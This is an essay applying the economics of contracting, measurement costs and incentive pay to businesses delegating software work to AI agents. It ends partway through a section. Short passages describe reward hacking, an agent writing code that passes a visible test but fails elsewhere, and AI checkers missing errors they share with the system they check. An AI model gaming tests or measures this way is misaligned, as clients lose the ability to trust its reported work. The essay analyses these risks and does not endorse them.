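# What the Economics of Outsourcing and Contracting Teaches about Delegating Work to AI Agents

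## Why work that is hard to inspect is hard to buy

The economics of contracting is the study of how people have others do work for them, and what goes wrong when the buyer cannot easily tell good work from bad. Economists developed its main ideas by studying cases such as used cars, coal deliveries and private prisons. These ideas are now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Businesses have begun to give them jobs that used to go to employees or outside firms.

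For example, an online shop wants its checkout program to accept discount codes. Someone writes the change, the page loads, a code takes ten percent off the bill, and orders go through. But when a customer returns one item out of several, the program now refunds the full price instead of the discounted one. Nobody notices until the accounts fail to balance a month later. The shop could see from the first day that the change ran, but it would have had to pay someone to check anything more.

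The shop is the client, the party that delegates work and bears the result. It could give the job to a programmer on its staff, whose manager can watch her work, tell her to look at returns, and call her back when the accounts are wrong. It could hire a contractor, an outside person or firm paid to do the work, such as a software company abroad that sends back finished code and an invoice. Or it could use an AI agent, which returns the code in minutes. The company that runs and sells the AI agent is the provider. Economists call the client the "principal" and the contractor the "agent", a word software companies later adopted for their own products.

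The fault in the refunds looks the same whoever writes the change, and finding it takes the same sort of effort. Measurement cost is the cost of finding out how much of the wanted quality a good or a piece of work contains, and the economist Yoram Barzel built a theory of markets on it. When the shop measures finished work to decide whether to accept it, that is called verification.

Inspection is one of several costs that come with buying work. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991) lists it alongside finding out prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts and arranging to settle disputes. These are transaction costs, the costs of arranging, supervising and enforcing a deal rather than of doing the work. Coase used them to explain why firms need managers if prices already coordinate the economy. His answer was that a firm exists where directing people costs less than striking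 a bargain for every task. On this account, the shop keeps a programmer on staff because it would otherwise have to bargain over every small change, and some changes would never happen because arranging them would cost more than they were worth.

### Hidden care and hidden quality

The offshore firm knows whether its programmer tested a return before sending the code, but the shop doesn't. Testing takes an hour, which the firm pays for, while the shop bears the loss if the programmer skips the test. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It occurs when a party takes less care than agreed because its actions are hidden and another party bears the loss. Even a firm that doesn't intend to cheat will tend to skip steps no client can see when it has six jobs due on Friday.

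Changing the form of the contract shifts this problem but doesn't remove it. Under an output-based contract, the shop pays for a result, such as a fixed sum for a working discount feature, and the firm keeps whatever it saves, including the hour it did not spend on returns. Under a process-based contract, the shop pays for time, or for following a prescribed method, and supervises the work. A firm that charges by the hour has no reason to skip the trial, but it has little reason to finish quickly either. The shop must also supervise people in another country, and it hired them partly to avoid supervising anyone. Economists have studied this choice extensively in the theory of incentive pay.

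Moral hazard concerns what a contractor does once it has the job, while adverse selection arises before hiring, when the client cannot tell good contractors from bad, which attracts bad contractors. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using second-hand cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") but buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, and owners of good cars keep them.

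Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can eliminate a market entirely. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. Buyers value every car more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth less than 1 to them. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car on offer is again worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold because there is no price that buyers will pay and owners will accept.

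Software firms do not usually vanish in this way, but they face the same pressure. A firm that tests returns has higher costs than one that does not, and it cannot charge more for the testing if both deliver code that looks alike. Akerlof counted the honest business that never takes place as a cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of cheated buyers. He also saw that merchants who can recognize and guarantee quality could make a living by doing so. The shop has less trouble judging its own programmer because it has seen her work for years, much as a car's owner learns its quality by driving it.

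### Seeing a fault and proving it

Suppose the shop finds the faulty refunds and the offshore firm's engineers agree that the program pays out too much. The shop may still have no claim, because it ordered a checkout that accepts discount codes and did not mention returns. Contract theorists would call the fault observable, since both sides can see it, but not "verifiable", meaning that a court could not establish it as a breach. "Provable" is a safer word, because "verifiable" can also suggest checking finished work, which is different from convincing a judge.

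Much of the theory of incomplete contracts, meaning contracts that leave important things out, starts from cases like this. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Hart's other example is the private prison. American prison contracts specify food, hygiene and health care in detail, but Hart and two colleagues judged them seriously incomplete on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract.

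Hart's remedy is ownership, because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. A power plant that buys the mine can order low-ash coal, and a shop with its own programmer can tell her to fix the returns. But a mine manager who becomes an employee needs permission to try out her ideas and may lose part of the gain from them, so she has less reason to look for improvements.

A serious theoretical objection to this emphasis on proof is that, if both sides know the truth, a cleverly written contract might get them to reveal it. Hart describes such a scheme, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. The mine manager states her cost of supplying coal, on which her payment depends, and the plant may accept the figure or challenge it with a lower one. If the plant challenges it, the manager pays a large fine and is offered a price halfway between the two figures. If she accepts the offer,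 she has shown that her stated cost was too high, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant must pay a fine of its own. Neither side then gains by lying, and a court needs to know nothing about coal. Hart accepts the logic, but eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their scheme, he knew of no contract that used such a scheme. He concluded that real parties are not as rational as the theory requires. A client buying a small software change will therefore continue to face a gap between what it can see and what it can prove.

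A buyer who can prove that work was faulty may still not find it worth suing. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a load of fresh fruit that arrives on time but below standard because the truck's cooling failed. Both sides agree on the facts, but a buyer with no future dealings to consider sues only when the damages exceed the cost of suing. The parties can reduce that cost by fixing the damages in the contract, though a court must still decide whether there was a breach and whether the sum is reasonable. MacLeod's other means of enforcement is reputation, because a seller who hopes for more business has something to lose even when nobody goes to court.

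The timing of the check also affects what a client can prove. The New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014) gives that state's rule for goods. Once a buyer accepts goods, it must pay the contract rate for them and has the burden of proving any breach. A buyer who fails to notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time loses every remedy. Whether a commissioned change to a program counts as goods is a separate legal question, but under a rule like this, a client is clearly better off inspecting work before accepting it.

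### What a check is worth

Some invented figures can help show how much the shop should spend on checking work. Doing the job correctly in-house costs $800. An outside supplier charges $50 and gets the job wrong 20 percent of the time. If the shop accepts work with an error, it loses $1,500 to wrong refunds and emergency repairs. A check costs $120 and catches 90 percent of errors, and each error it catches costs $100 to repair.

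| Expected cost to the shop | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's price | 50 | 50 |
| Check | 0 | 120 |
| Repair of errors caught | 0 | 18 |
| Loss from errors accepted | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 350 | 218 |

Without a check, the shop pays 50 and faces a one-in-five chance of losing 1,500, for an average cost of 350. With a check, 18 jobs in a hundred need a repair at 100 each, and 2 in a hundred still slip through and lose the shop 1,500 each, so the average cost is 218. Both figures are far below the 800 it costs to use the shop's own programmer. With a check, the shop could spend up to 582 more on transaction costs missing from the table, such as writing and explaining the order, before its own programmer became the better choice.

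The check turns a loss of 1,500 into a repair of 100 in 18 percent of jobs. This saves an average of 0.18 × 1,400, or 252, per job, so the shop should check only while checking costs less than that, whatever the supplier charges. Cutting the supplier's price by nine tenths, from 50 to 5, lowers the total with a check from 218 to 173, a saving of 45. Halving the cost of the check would save 60.

The error rate matters much more. If the supplier were wrong in 5 percent of jobs instead of 20, a check would be worth only 63, and the shop would do better to skip it and pay 125 on average. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 9.5 percent. If the supplier were wrong in 40 percent of jobs, the average cost would be 266 with a check and 650 without one.

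A real client does not know which of these suppliers it has hired. It may have chosen a worse one than it thinks (adverse selection), or a decent one may have become careless (moral hazard). Either problem raises the error rate in the calculation. The 90 percent is also a guess, because a client may not learn for a long time that it missed a fault.

### Why AI agents raise the question again

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) assumes that AI agents lower the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the task depends on an expert's wage and experience and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, which may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. If this assumption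 is right, many clients will be in the position of the shop at a price of 5, where checking accounts for 120 of the 173 spent.

An AI agent also earns no wage and has no career to protect. Its provider wants the client's future business, but the system that writes the code gains no free time by doing less. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that its work can still differ from what the client wants because of gaps in the instructions and in what each side knows. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds severe moral hazard where the bill depends on the computation used, because the client sees only the final output. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports an ongoing debate over whether moral hazard applies to AI agents at all.

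Some of economists' advice to clients works only because contractors want to be paid and hired again. Other advice, like the limit of 252 on the shop's check, applies to any supplier who is sometimes wrong and whose work is costly to inspect. Telling the two kinds apart takes evidence, and the longest record comes from human contractors.

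## Theory of measurement costs in markets

In the discount-code example, the shop paid $120 for a check, but the arithmetic didn't show why the shop should do the checking instead of its supplier. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, worked out who measures a good, when they measure it, and how buyers and sellers avoid measuring it more than they need to. He kept every assumption of the textbook competitive market except that people know what they are buying, and assumed instead that finding out is costly.

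Measurement can be costly even for simple goods. Barzel describes a sporting goods store that marked sneakers down to almost a third of the regular price because they lacked size markings. He inferred that measuring the shoes, and perhaps convincing customers that nothing else was wrong with them, would have cost the store more than half the retail price.

### Who inspects the oranges

Barzel's main example is a shopper who wants orange juice. Weighing an orange is cheap, but the skin hides how much juice it holds. Barzel assumes that all the juice is equally good, that oranges differ in how much they hold, and that nobody can squeeze one in the store. Buyers and sellers can both estimate the amount of juice, and a more accurate estimate costs more. Each seller sorts oranges into bins, posts a price per pound for each bin, and lets customers pick.

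A buyer who wants only oranges from the top quarter of a bin must inspect four, on average, for each one she keeps, so each orange costs her the posted price plus the cost of four inspections. If the price is low enough that she will settle for the top third, she needs only three inspections. In general, a buyer who keeps a share q of what she inspects spends p + c/q per orange kept, where p is the price and c is the cost of one inspection. Picking benefits her most when the oranges vary a lot, because a very juicy orange is a bargain and a very dry one is no more trouble to reject than a slightly dry one.

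The seller can make picking pointless by sorting the oranges more finely, since customers take whatever is nearest when the oranges in a bin are nearly alike. Barzel argues that sellers will sort just finely enough to stop buyers from picking. A seller who sorts measures each orange only once, while buyers who sort measure each one at least once and may measure it again after another buyer puts it back. If an inspection costs the seller no more than it costs a buyer, the total cost of price and inspection is lower when the seller sorts, so competition pushes sellers to do it.

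Surprisingly, buyers end up paying less overall if inspection becomes more expensive for them alone, perhaps because the store forbids handling the fruit. Sellers can then sort more roughly without prompting buyers to pick through the oranges, and competition leads sellers to pass on the saving. But this holds only if buyers can still tell which seller's oranges are good on the whole. If they can't, a seller can more easily attract them with overpriced fruit, and they have to rely on past experience, reputation or a warranty.

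The case for leaving measurement to the seller is weaker when a good has many attributes. If a seller sorted oranges by juice, sweetness, size and ripeness, each orange might end up in its own bin. Sellers therefore sort by a few attributes, and buyers pick by the rest. Barzel expects buyers to put too much effort into picking, because they pay the seller nothing for the extra value they find. A buyer keeps looking until another dollar of effort brings her only a dollar of value, and much of that effort only determines which customer gets the better fruit. Software has far more attributes than an orange. A supplier who confirms that a discount code works has checked one of them, and that check would not have found the shop's faulty refunds.

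### Four ways to inspect less

Buyers and sellers both gain from arrangements that cut out surplus inspection. Barzel discusses four.

A warranty lets buyers measure quality while using the product, when doing so takes little effort. The owner of a new car finds its defects by driving it. Without a warranty, she would examine several cars before choosing, so a seller who offers a warranty can charge for the inspections it saves her as well as for the expected repairs. Barzel predicts warranties where the seller can easily confirm the buyer's complaint, which is why they are routine for new cars but not for used ones. He also predicts that sellers who promise compensation will sell a larger share of defective units than sellers who don't, since they leave part of the quality control to their customers.

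A share contract ties payment to the outcome. If publishers bid lump sums for a novel, each would have to research how well it might sell, which sales will soon reveal anyway. A royalty lets them skip most of that research. A publisher with many books can bear risk more easily than one author can, so if the purpose of sharing were to spread risk, as economists often suggest, publishers should buy books outright. Barzel expects royalties to be most common where value is hardest to judge at signing, as with new authors, first editions and novels. But royalties also lead publishers to advertise less, because they must share the extra revenue with the author.

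Brand names help where quality is hard to measure at the time of sale and the seller cannot easily verify a complaint later. Someone buying a six-pack of beer touches one or two bottles to check that they are cold, so the seller could chill only the bottles within easy reach. Similarly, a rope maker could strengthen only the exposed end. A brand reassures the buyer because one bad item hurts sales of everything else under that name. Barzel therefore expects brands to cover a wider range of products when the goods are harder to measure or guarantee. He also expects the quality of branded goods to stay steady, since even an improvement at the old price would lead customers to sort through the items again.

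Finally, sellers can suppress information. Grocers sell apples in opaque bags, and De Beers chose diamonds for its approved dealers without letting them pick among different lots. Buyers accept this only if they trust the selection to be fair on average, but then they will pay more, because nobody has spent time picking. Barzel predicts fewer bagged apples in shops that serve passing tourists. He also explains the American medical profession's old restrictions on advertising as a way to stop patients from shopping around. That explanation is generous to the profession, which also controlled entry, and Barzel concedes that his assumption of free entry fails there.

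### Measures that sellers can manipulate

Measuring quality becomes harder when sellers can improve the measure without improving the good. Suppose buyers can't taste apples in the store, so they judge them by redness, and growers discover a fertilizer that makes apples redder without changing their taste. Growers will use it, and a grower who doesn't will lose money unless he can convince buyers that his paler apples taste as good.

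Barzel explains why this need not make color useless. The fertilizer adds the least color to apples that are already red, so treated apples look more alike than untreated ones. Each further dose adds less color and less revenue, and growers stop when another dose would cost more than it earns. Redness still indicates taste, though less reliably, and growers have spent money on fertilizer that did not improve the apples' taste. Barzel presumes that the measures in use closely track what buyers want and are hard to manipulate.

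Commodity futures are an extreme case, because traders deal strictly by written specification and need not know or trust each other. Barzel reports that farm products traded this way tend to be known as "garbage" grade even though they meet every stated requirement. Producers neglect the qualities that the specification leaves out, as the mine in Hart's example could neglect ash.

A grower can use the fertilizer without intending to deceive anyone. He sees from prices that customers value redness, and he supplies it. Similarly, developers train AI agents by scoring what they produce, and an agent can learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It requires only a process that selects for the measured quality, not a wish for pay or leisure.

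### Why employers pay for time

Measurement costs also affect which work a company does itself. Barzel imagines a production line of one-person firms. Each worker buys a half-finished article, works on it and sells it to the next, much as workers in several Birmingham industries did in the 1860s. Nobody has a reason to slack, because each worker earns only the value he adds. But the next worker has to judge what the half-finished article is worth, and if he can't tell by looking at it, he must watch it being made.

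A single step whose output is hard to measure causes little trouble. Airlines, for instance, send engineers to inspect their planes while Boeing builds them. When two steps in a row are hard to measure, the third worker must watch both earlier workers, since the second gains by exaggerating the first's input. In a line of five such workers, later workers would have to make ten checks on earlier ones, while a single employer could check each worker once. Barzel concludes that separate firms trade with each other where output is cheap to measure, and that elsewhere one firm covers several steps and pays its employees for their input, such as their hours.

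Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, base their theory of the firm on a different measurement problem. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the total weight loaded does not show how much each contributed. Each can slack off and bear only part of the loss. The team does better if someone specializes in watching the others, and to keep that person from slacking too, they let him keep whatever remains after he has paid them. Alchian and Demsetz expect firms to form where teamwork raises output but hides individual contributions, and where watching people is a cheap way to estimate those contributions.

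Supervisors can manage dock workers well by watching them, but this works badly for lawyers, because a supervisor who directed the preparation of a case in detail would have to do much of it himself. Alchian and Demsetz expect small profit-sharing partnerships for such work. They also doubt that every measurement problem calls for a firm. If the quality of wheat depends on how a farmer grew it, the buyer can send an inspector to the farm without buying the farm.

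Their theory explicitly assumes that workers enjoy leisure. If the two loaders did not mind the work, neither would ease off. Barzel's oranges, by contrast, vary even when no one shirks, so buyers would still want to pick through them if every grower were honest. His sorting argument therefore applies to an AI agent that gains nothing from idleness. The truck-loading argument does not apply directly to such an agent, but it may apply to the provider, which saves money when its system uses less computing power on a job.

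Barzel (2005), in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, later distinguished measurements by who must be convinced by them. A buyer who relies on a contractual guarantee needs an objective measurement that the state can verify when it enforces the guarantee. A buyer in a long-term relationship can rely on her own subjective judgment, since she can stop buying. Most deals combine the two. The shop could write into a contract that a refund must equal the price the customer paid, but it would have to rely on the prospect of future orders to get code that its own programmer finds pleasant to work with. Barzel (2004), in *Standards and the Form of Agreement*, predicts that cheaper measurement will encourage common standards, which will let contracts govern more of what was previously left to relationships.

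There is little evidence for this theory. Barzel warned that his examples illustrate the theory and do not test it, and elsewhere described himself as an armchair economist. Zylbersztajn (2018) observes in *Measurement Costs and Governance* that the theory has led to far less empirical work than its main rival, in which firms exist to protect investments that would lose value outside one particular relationship. In 1991 Oliver Williamson, the leading figure in that rival tradition, added measurability to his list of what matters in a transaction, but according to Zylbersztajn, researchers did not follow it up. The predictions about warranties and royalties are best treated as reasoned conjectures.

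### Buying several attempts from an AI agent

An AI agent can do the same job four times for little money, and the client can keep the best result. Like a shopper picking through a bin, the client then inspects four pieces of work to use one.

Suppose the shop wants a new product page, and each attempt is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,500. An attempt costs $5, and judging one properly costs $120. On average, the best of n attempts is worth n/(n + 1) of $1,500. These invented figures give the following results, in dollars.

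| Attempts | Average value of the best | Net value if judging costs 120 each | Net value if judging costs 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, accepted unseen | 750 | 745 | 745 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 750 | 966 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 750 | 1,074 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,132 |
| 8 | 1,333 | 333 | 1,197 |

When judging an attempt costs $120, it uses up almost everything the shop gains from having a choice. Even if the attempts were free, judging four would leave the shop with $720, less than the $750 it would get by accepting the first one unseen. When judging costs $12, the shop gains from ordering as many as eight. The benefit of cheap repeated attempts depends mainly on the cost of judging them. The figures assume that the attempts vary independently. If the AI agent misreads the order the same way each time, the shop pays to judge the same mistake four times.

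The comparison with oranges is imperfect, because a shopper puts a rejected orange back for someone else to inspect, while a client deletes a rejected draft. With drafts, the duplication comes from many clients separately looking for the same kinds of fault. Maloney (1999), in *A Study in Property Rights*, a set of lecture notes on Barzel's theory, writes that repeated sorting is efficient when buyers are looking for different things and wasteful when they are all looking for the same thing. Only the shop can judge which product page suits its brand. But if a hundred shops each check whether their pages load on a phone, they are doing work that the provider could do for all of them.

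### Who can check most cheaply

The provider is usually better placed to check for faults that every client wants to avoid. It can run each attempt through the same automated checks, discard the failures and deliver one result. Like someone buying a bag of apples, the client does not see what was rejected, but it does not have to do the sorting if it trusts the selection. The provider knows much less about what a particular client wants. It may not know, for instance, that the shop's accountants treat discounts and returns separately.

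The shop has that knowledge, so it is best placed to judge attributes peculiar to its business. A third party makes sense where many clients need the same assurance and none of them trusts the seller to give it. A home builder's client hires an architect for this purpose, and a futures exchange certifies what its members trade. But an outside inspector must be paid and can check only what someone has told it to look for.

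Users often discover faults at no extra cost, which makes warranties attractive. Measurement at the time of use works when the person who notices the fault also suffers from it and the loss is small enough to repair afterwards. For example, a customer who cannot apply a discount code will complain at once, but one who receives too large a refund has no reason to report it, and the shop will have lost the money before anyone looks.

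Having only the provider measure quality saves money only if the client believes the result. Otherwise, the client repeats checks that the provider has already paid for. A summary stating that all tests passed is weak evidence, because the provider chose what to show. The client can limit the problem without repeating every check by picking some finished jobs at random and examining them thoroughly. This gives the provider a reason to do every job well, since any of them might be picked. A provider with a valuable brand has more to lose if the client finds faults. This safeguard depends on the provider wanting future business.

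### When doing becomes cheaper than checking

Catalini and colleagues apply the idea of measurement cost to a whole economy in which AI agents can do more and more. They write the cost of automating a task as H / (K × (A + P)), where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private data. The cost of verifying the task is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before the quality of the work becomes known, and S is the expert's experience.

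A company automates a task when automation costs less than human labor. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the amount budgeted for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four regimes, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: 45 | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 |
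| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: 15 | Pure Tacit Zone: 15 |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. In this example, it is 70 percent minus 60 percent, or 10 percentage points. However, 25 of the 100 tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The gap is smaller than that because the 60 percent includes 15 artisan tasks, which are affordable to verify but not cheap to automate, so counting them doesn't make any automated work safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks like the 25.

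They expect the gap to widen because growing computing power keeps lowering the cost to automate, while automation takes over the junior work through which people become experts. The loss of junior work reduces S, and in their formula halving S doubles the cost of verification. Hiring better experts may not help, since verification becomes more expensive if wages rise faster than experience does.

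The formula's treatment of delay deserves some skepticism. It multiplies the expert's wage by the whole time until it is clear whether the work was good, even if examining the work takes only an hour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that whoever approves the work remains responsible for it throughout, and they allow experience to shorten the effective delay. This is reasonable for a venture capital investment, which nobody can test in advance. It fits the shop's refunds poorly, because the fault took a month to surface but a $120 check would probably have found it on the first day.

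A company facing high verification costs can have another AI system do the checking. In the model, verification then costs as much as a human check or a machine check, whichever is less. The price of a machine check falls toward zero as computing power grows, so almost everything in the model becomes affordable to verify. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker trained on the same data as the system it checks will tend to accept that system's mistakes. They represent this with a penalty that speeds up the drift between what AI agents do and what people intended. They assume the size of the penalty rather than estimating it.

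We can use the shop's figures to estimate what such shared mistakes could cost. Suppose the AI agent charges $5 per job and gets 20 percent of jobs wrong, and an AI checker charges $1. If the checker caught 90 percent of errors, as the human checker does, the average cost per job would be $54. But suppose it cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90 percent of the rest. Then 11 in every 100 jobs would have an undetected error, and the average cost would be $180, slightly more than the $173 with a human check but much less than the $305 with no check. The AI checker is worth its $1 fee in either case. The danger is that the shop believes its average cost is $54 and dismisses the person who could have found the remaining errors.

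### Proofs and automated tests

Catalini and colleagues assume that human time limits how much work anyone can verify, but mathematics is a clear exception. If someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm every step. The program applies fixed logical rules and has not learned from the same text as the AI system that wrote the proof, so it does not share that system's blind spots. A person must still read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they express what was intended, but this takes no longer for a proof of a million lines than for one of a hundred. Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs as "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than understanding how it was reached.

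Automated tests also turn a repeated human cost into a single one. The shop could pay $120 for a test that returns one item from a discounted order and compares the refund with the price paid. If the test runs on 100 later changes to the program, it costs $1.20 per change plus a little computing time. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and an AI agent that can see the test may write code that passes it and fails elsewhere. A passed test, like redness in apples, is evidence of quality only while it is hard to produce without that quality. A checked proof is much harder to fake, but it guarantees only the theorem as written.

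Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once a machine can measure it, as with a unit test (a small automatic test of one part of a program). They call only the remaining checks verification. This makes the premise that verification needs people true by definition, and so hard to refute. The practical question becomes how much verification remains and whether it grows with the amount of work.

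For the shop, that depends on what its people still have to do. If they only decide how refunds should behave, they do so once, no matter how many changes the AI agent makes afterwards. If they must read every change for problems nobody has anticipated, their workload grows with the agent's output, and cheaper AI agents will keep them busier. Until someone thought of testing a return, the shop's people could catch the refund fault only by reading the changes.

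## Theory of pay when effort is hidden

Checking finds faults only after the contractor has made them. A client can also try to prevent faults by paying in a way that gives the contractor a reason to take care. The client can't see how much care the contractor takes, so it has to tie pay to something it can see, such as output, which depends partly on luck.

### Paying a share of the result

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the standard model of this problem. Suppose the contractor is a freelance programmer who puts in effort e, which the client cannot observe. His output is e plus noise, which averages zero, has variance v, and covers luck and errors in measuring the output. The client pays him a fixed sum plus a share b of the output. He earns a flat fee if b is 0 and keeps all the output if b is 1, in which case the fixed sum is probably a payment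 from him to the client for the right to do the job.

The programmer dislikes effort and risk. In the simplest version, effort costs him ½ce², where c measures how steeply the cost rises. A risky income is worth ½rb²v less to him than a safe one with the same average, where r measures his risk aversion. He works until another unit of effort costs him as much as it earns him, so ce = b and his effort is b/c.

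To find the best share, we add up what the two sides gain. The pay cancels out, since one side gives what the other receives. What remains is the expected output, minus the cost of effort, minus the cost of risk:

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²v

This total is largest when b = 1/(1 + r·c·v). Both sides want the share that makes it largest, because they can use the fixed sum to divide the gain however they like. With r = 2 and c = 1, the model gives these results:

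| Variance of the noise (v) | Best share (b) | Effort at the best share | Total gain at the best share | Total gain if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −4 |

When v is 0.5, a programmer who keeps all his output works twice as hard as one who keeps half, but the risk he bears uses up the whole gain. Better measurement lowers v. In the table, reducing v from 4.5 to 0.5 raises the total gain from 0.05 to 0.25, so a client should be willing to spend up to 0.20 on measurement that achieves this.

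A straight share is harder to game than a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Once she has reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, she does better to hold back sales for the next month. Under a straight share, one more sale earns her the same amount whenever she makes it.

Hidden effort sometimes causes no loss. If there is no noise, low output proves low effort. If the noise has a known limit, output lower than bad luck could explain also proves it. In either case, a harsh enough penalty for such output will keep the programmer working. There is also no loss if he doesn't mind risk, because r is then 0 and the best share is 1. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a client gains nothing by monitoring such a contractor.

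A large software firm comes close to that last case, since a loss on one job hardly matters to it. But a client can hand over the whole result only if both sides can measure that result. Many other things affect the online shop's sales, so it cannot measure the gain from a good checkout or sell that gain to the firm that writes the code.

### Which information should affect pay

A client often has information beyond the final output, such as a log of the tests the contractor ran or the results other contractors got on similar jobs. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that using such a signal in the contract is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the contractor's action that the output doesn't. Even a very noisy signal that meets this condition is worth using if it costs nothing to collect, because the contract can give it little weight.

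One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from parts he cannot control. If the client can find out which part failed, it should pay him more when the fault was in one of those parts. The client can then give him the same reason to work while exposing him to less bad luck.

Information that reveals nothing about effort should not affect pay. Holmström gives the example of accident insurance where the customer's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage. An insurer that doesn't mind risk should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large the loss. Likewise, testing affects whether the shop's refund fault occurs, but the amount lost depends on how many customers happen to return goods that month. A fixed penalty for the fault would give the offshore firm as much reason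 to test as a penalty that grew with the loss, and would expose it to less risk.

The best contract rewards results as if the client were using them to infer how hard the contractor worked. Holmström points out in his lecture that this is odd, because the client in the model already knows how hard the contractor will work under the contract it has offered. The client must still reward evidence of effort, since otherwise the contractor would have no reason to make the effort.

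The result also supports checking only some of the work. A client can investigate only when output is poor, or pick jobs at random, and still learn something useful at lower cost. If a check reveals effort exactly and the client can impose any penalty it likes, even a tiny chance of a check is enough to deter shirking. Real clients can't impose unlimited penalties, because a contractor can lose only so much before it goes bankrupt. The theorem also doesn't show how much a signal is worth, so the shop can't use it to decide whether to pay $120 for one.

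### Rewarding speed and losing care

In the linear model, the contractor only decides how hard to work, but most jobs also require him to divide his time among tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a client can measure one part of a job but not another.

Suppose the freelancer can spend each hour on speed, by building features, or on care, by testing them. The shop can count features but can't see the testing. He cares only about his total hours and is content to work six a day without a bonus. A day's work is worth $100 times the square root of the product of the hours spent on speed and the hours spent on care, so three hours of each are worth $300.

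On a flat daily fee, the freelancer works six hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he spends three on features and three on testing, as the shop asks. If the shop adds a bonus for every feature, he stops testing, because it is just as tiring as working on features but earns him nothing extra. He may now work seven hours instead of six, but without testing the work is worth nothing to the shop. A smaller bonus doesn't help, because testing still earns him less than features do. The shop does best with no bonus, even if the freelancer doesn't mind risk. This shift of effort from unmeasured work to work that is measured and rewarded is called multitask distortion.

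The result is this extreme because the assumptions are. Work without any care is worthless in the example, and time on one task comes entirely at the expense of the other. Holmström and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the client can measure speed perfectly, the best bonus per unit of speed is

value of a unit of speed − k × value of a unit of care

where k is the amount of care lost for each unit of speed gained. If a unit of speed is worth $100 and a unit of care $150, the best bonus is $40 when k is 0.4 and zero when k is two thirds. If the two tasks help each other, as when early testing makes the rest of the work easier, k is negative and the bonus should be more than $100.

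Flat pay works only if the contractor does some careful work without a bonus. What he would do without one hardly matters in a model with one task, but it matters a great deal in a model with two, because that work is then the only source of care.

Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and make life miserable for the owner. Commercial construction contracts often do include such rewards. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed without losing quality, while a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the plans, which would cancel any deadline.

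A client can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that the client should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. The shop could pay a firm per feature and have a salaried employee do the testing. Dividing the job doesn't help with care that only the person writing the code can take, such as choosing a design that will be easy to change later.

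The theory also bears on whether to hire an employee or an outside contractor. Strong rewards for output would lead an employee to neglect the employer's equipment, but a contractor with the same rewards will look after his own equipment and reputation. This fits the fast-food chains that Holmström and Milgrom describe, where franchise owners keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In electronics, they report, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure what each one sold.

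### Measures that count useless work

A measure can also be accurate and still count the wrong things. Suppose measured output is the sum of useful work and manipulation, and the client benefits only from the useful work. Each activity costs the contractor half the square of the effort he puts into it. If he is paid a share b of measured output, he puts b units of effort into each activity. The total gain, which is the value of the useful work minus the cost of both activities, is then b − b². It is largest at b = ½ and falls to zero at b = 1. The best share is therefore below 1 even though the measure contains no noise and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

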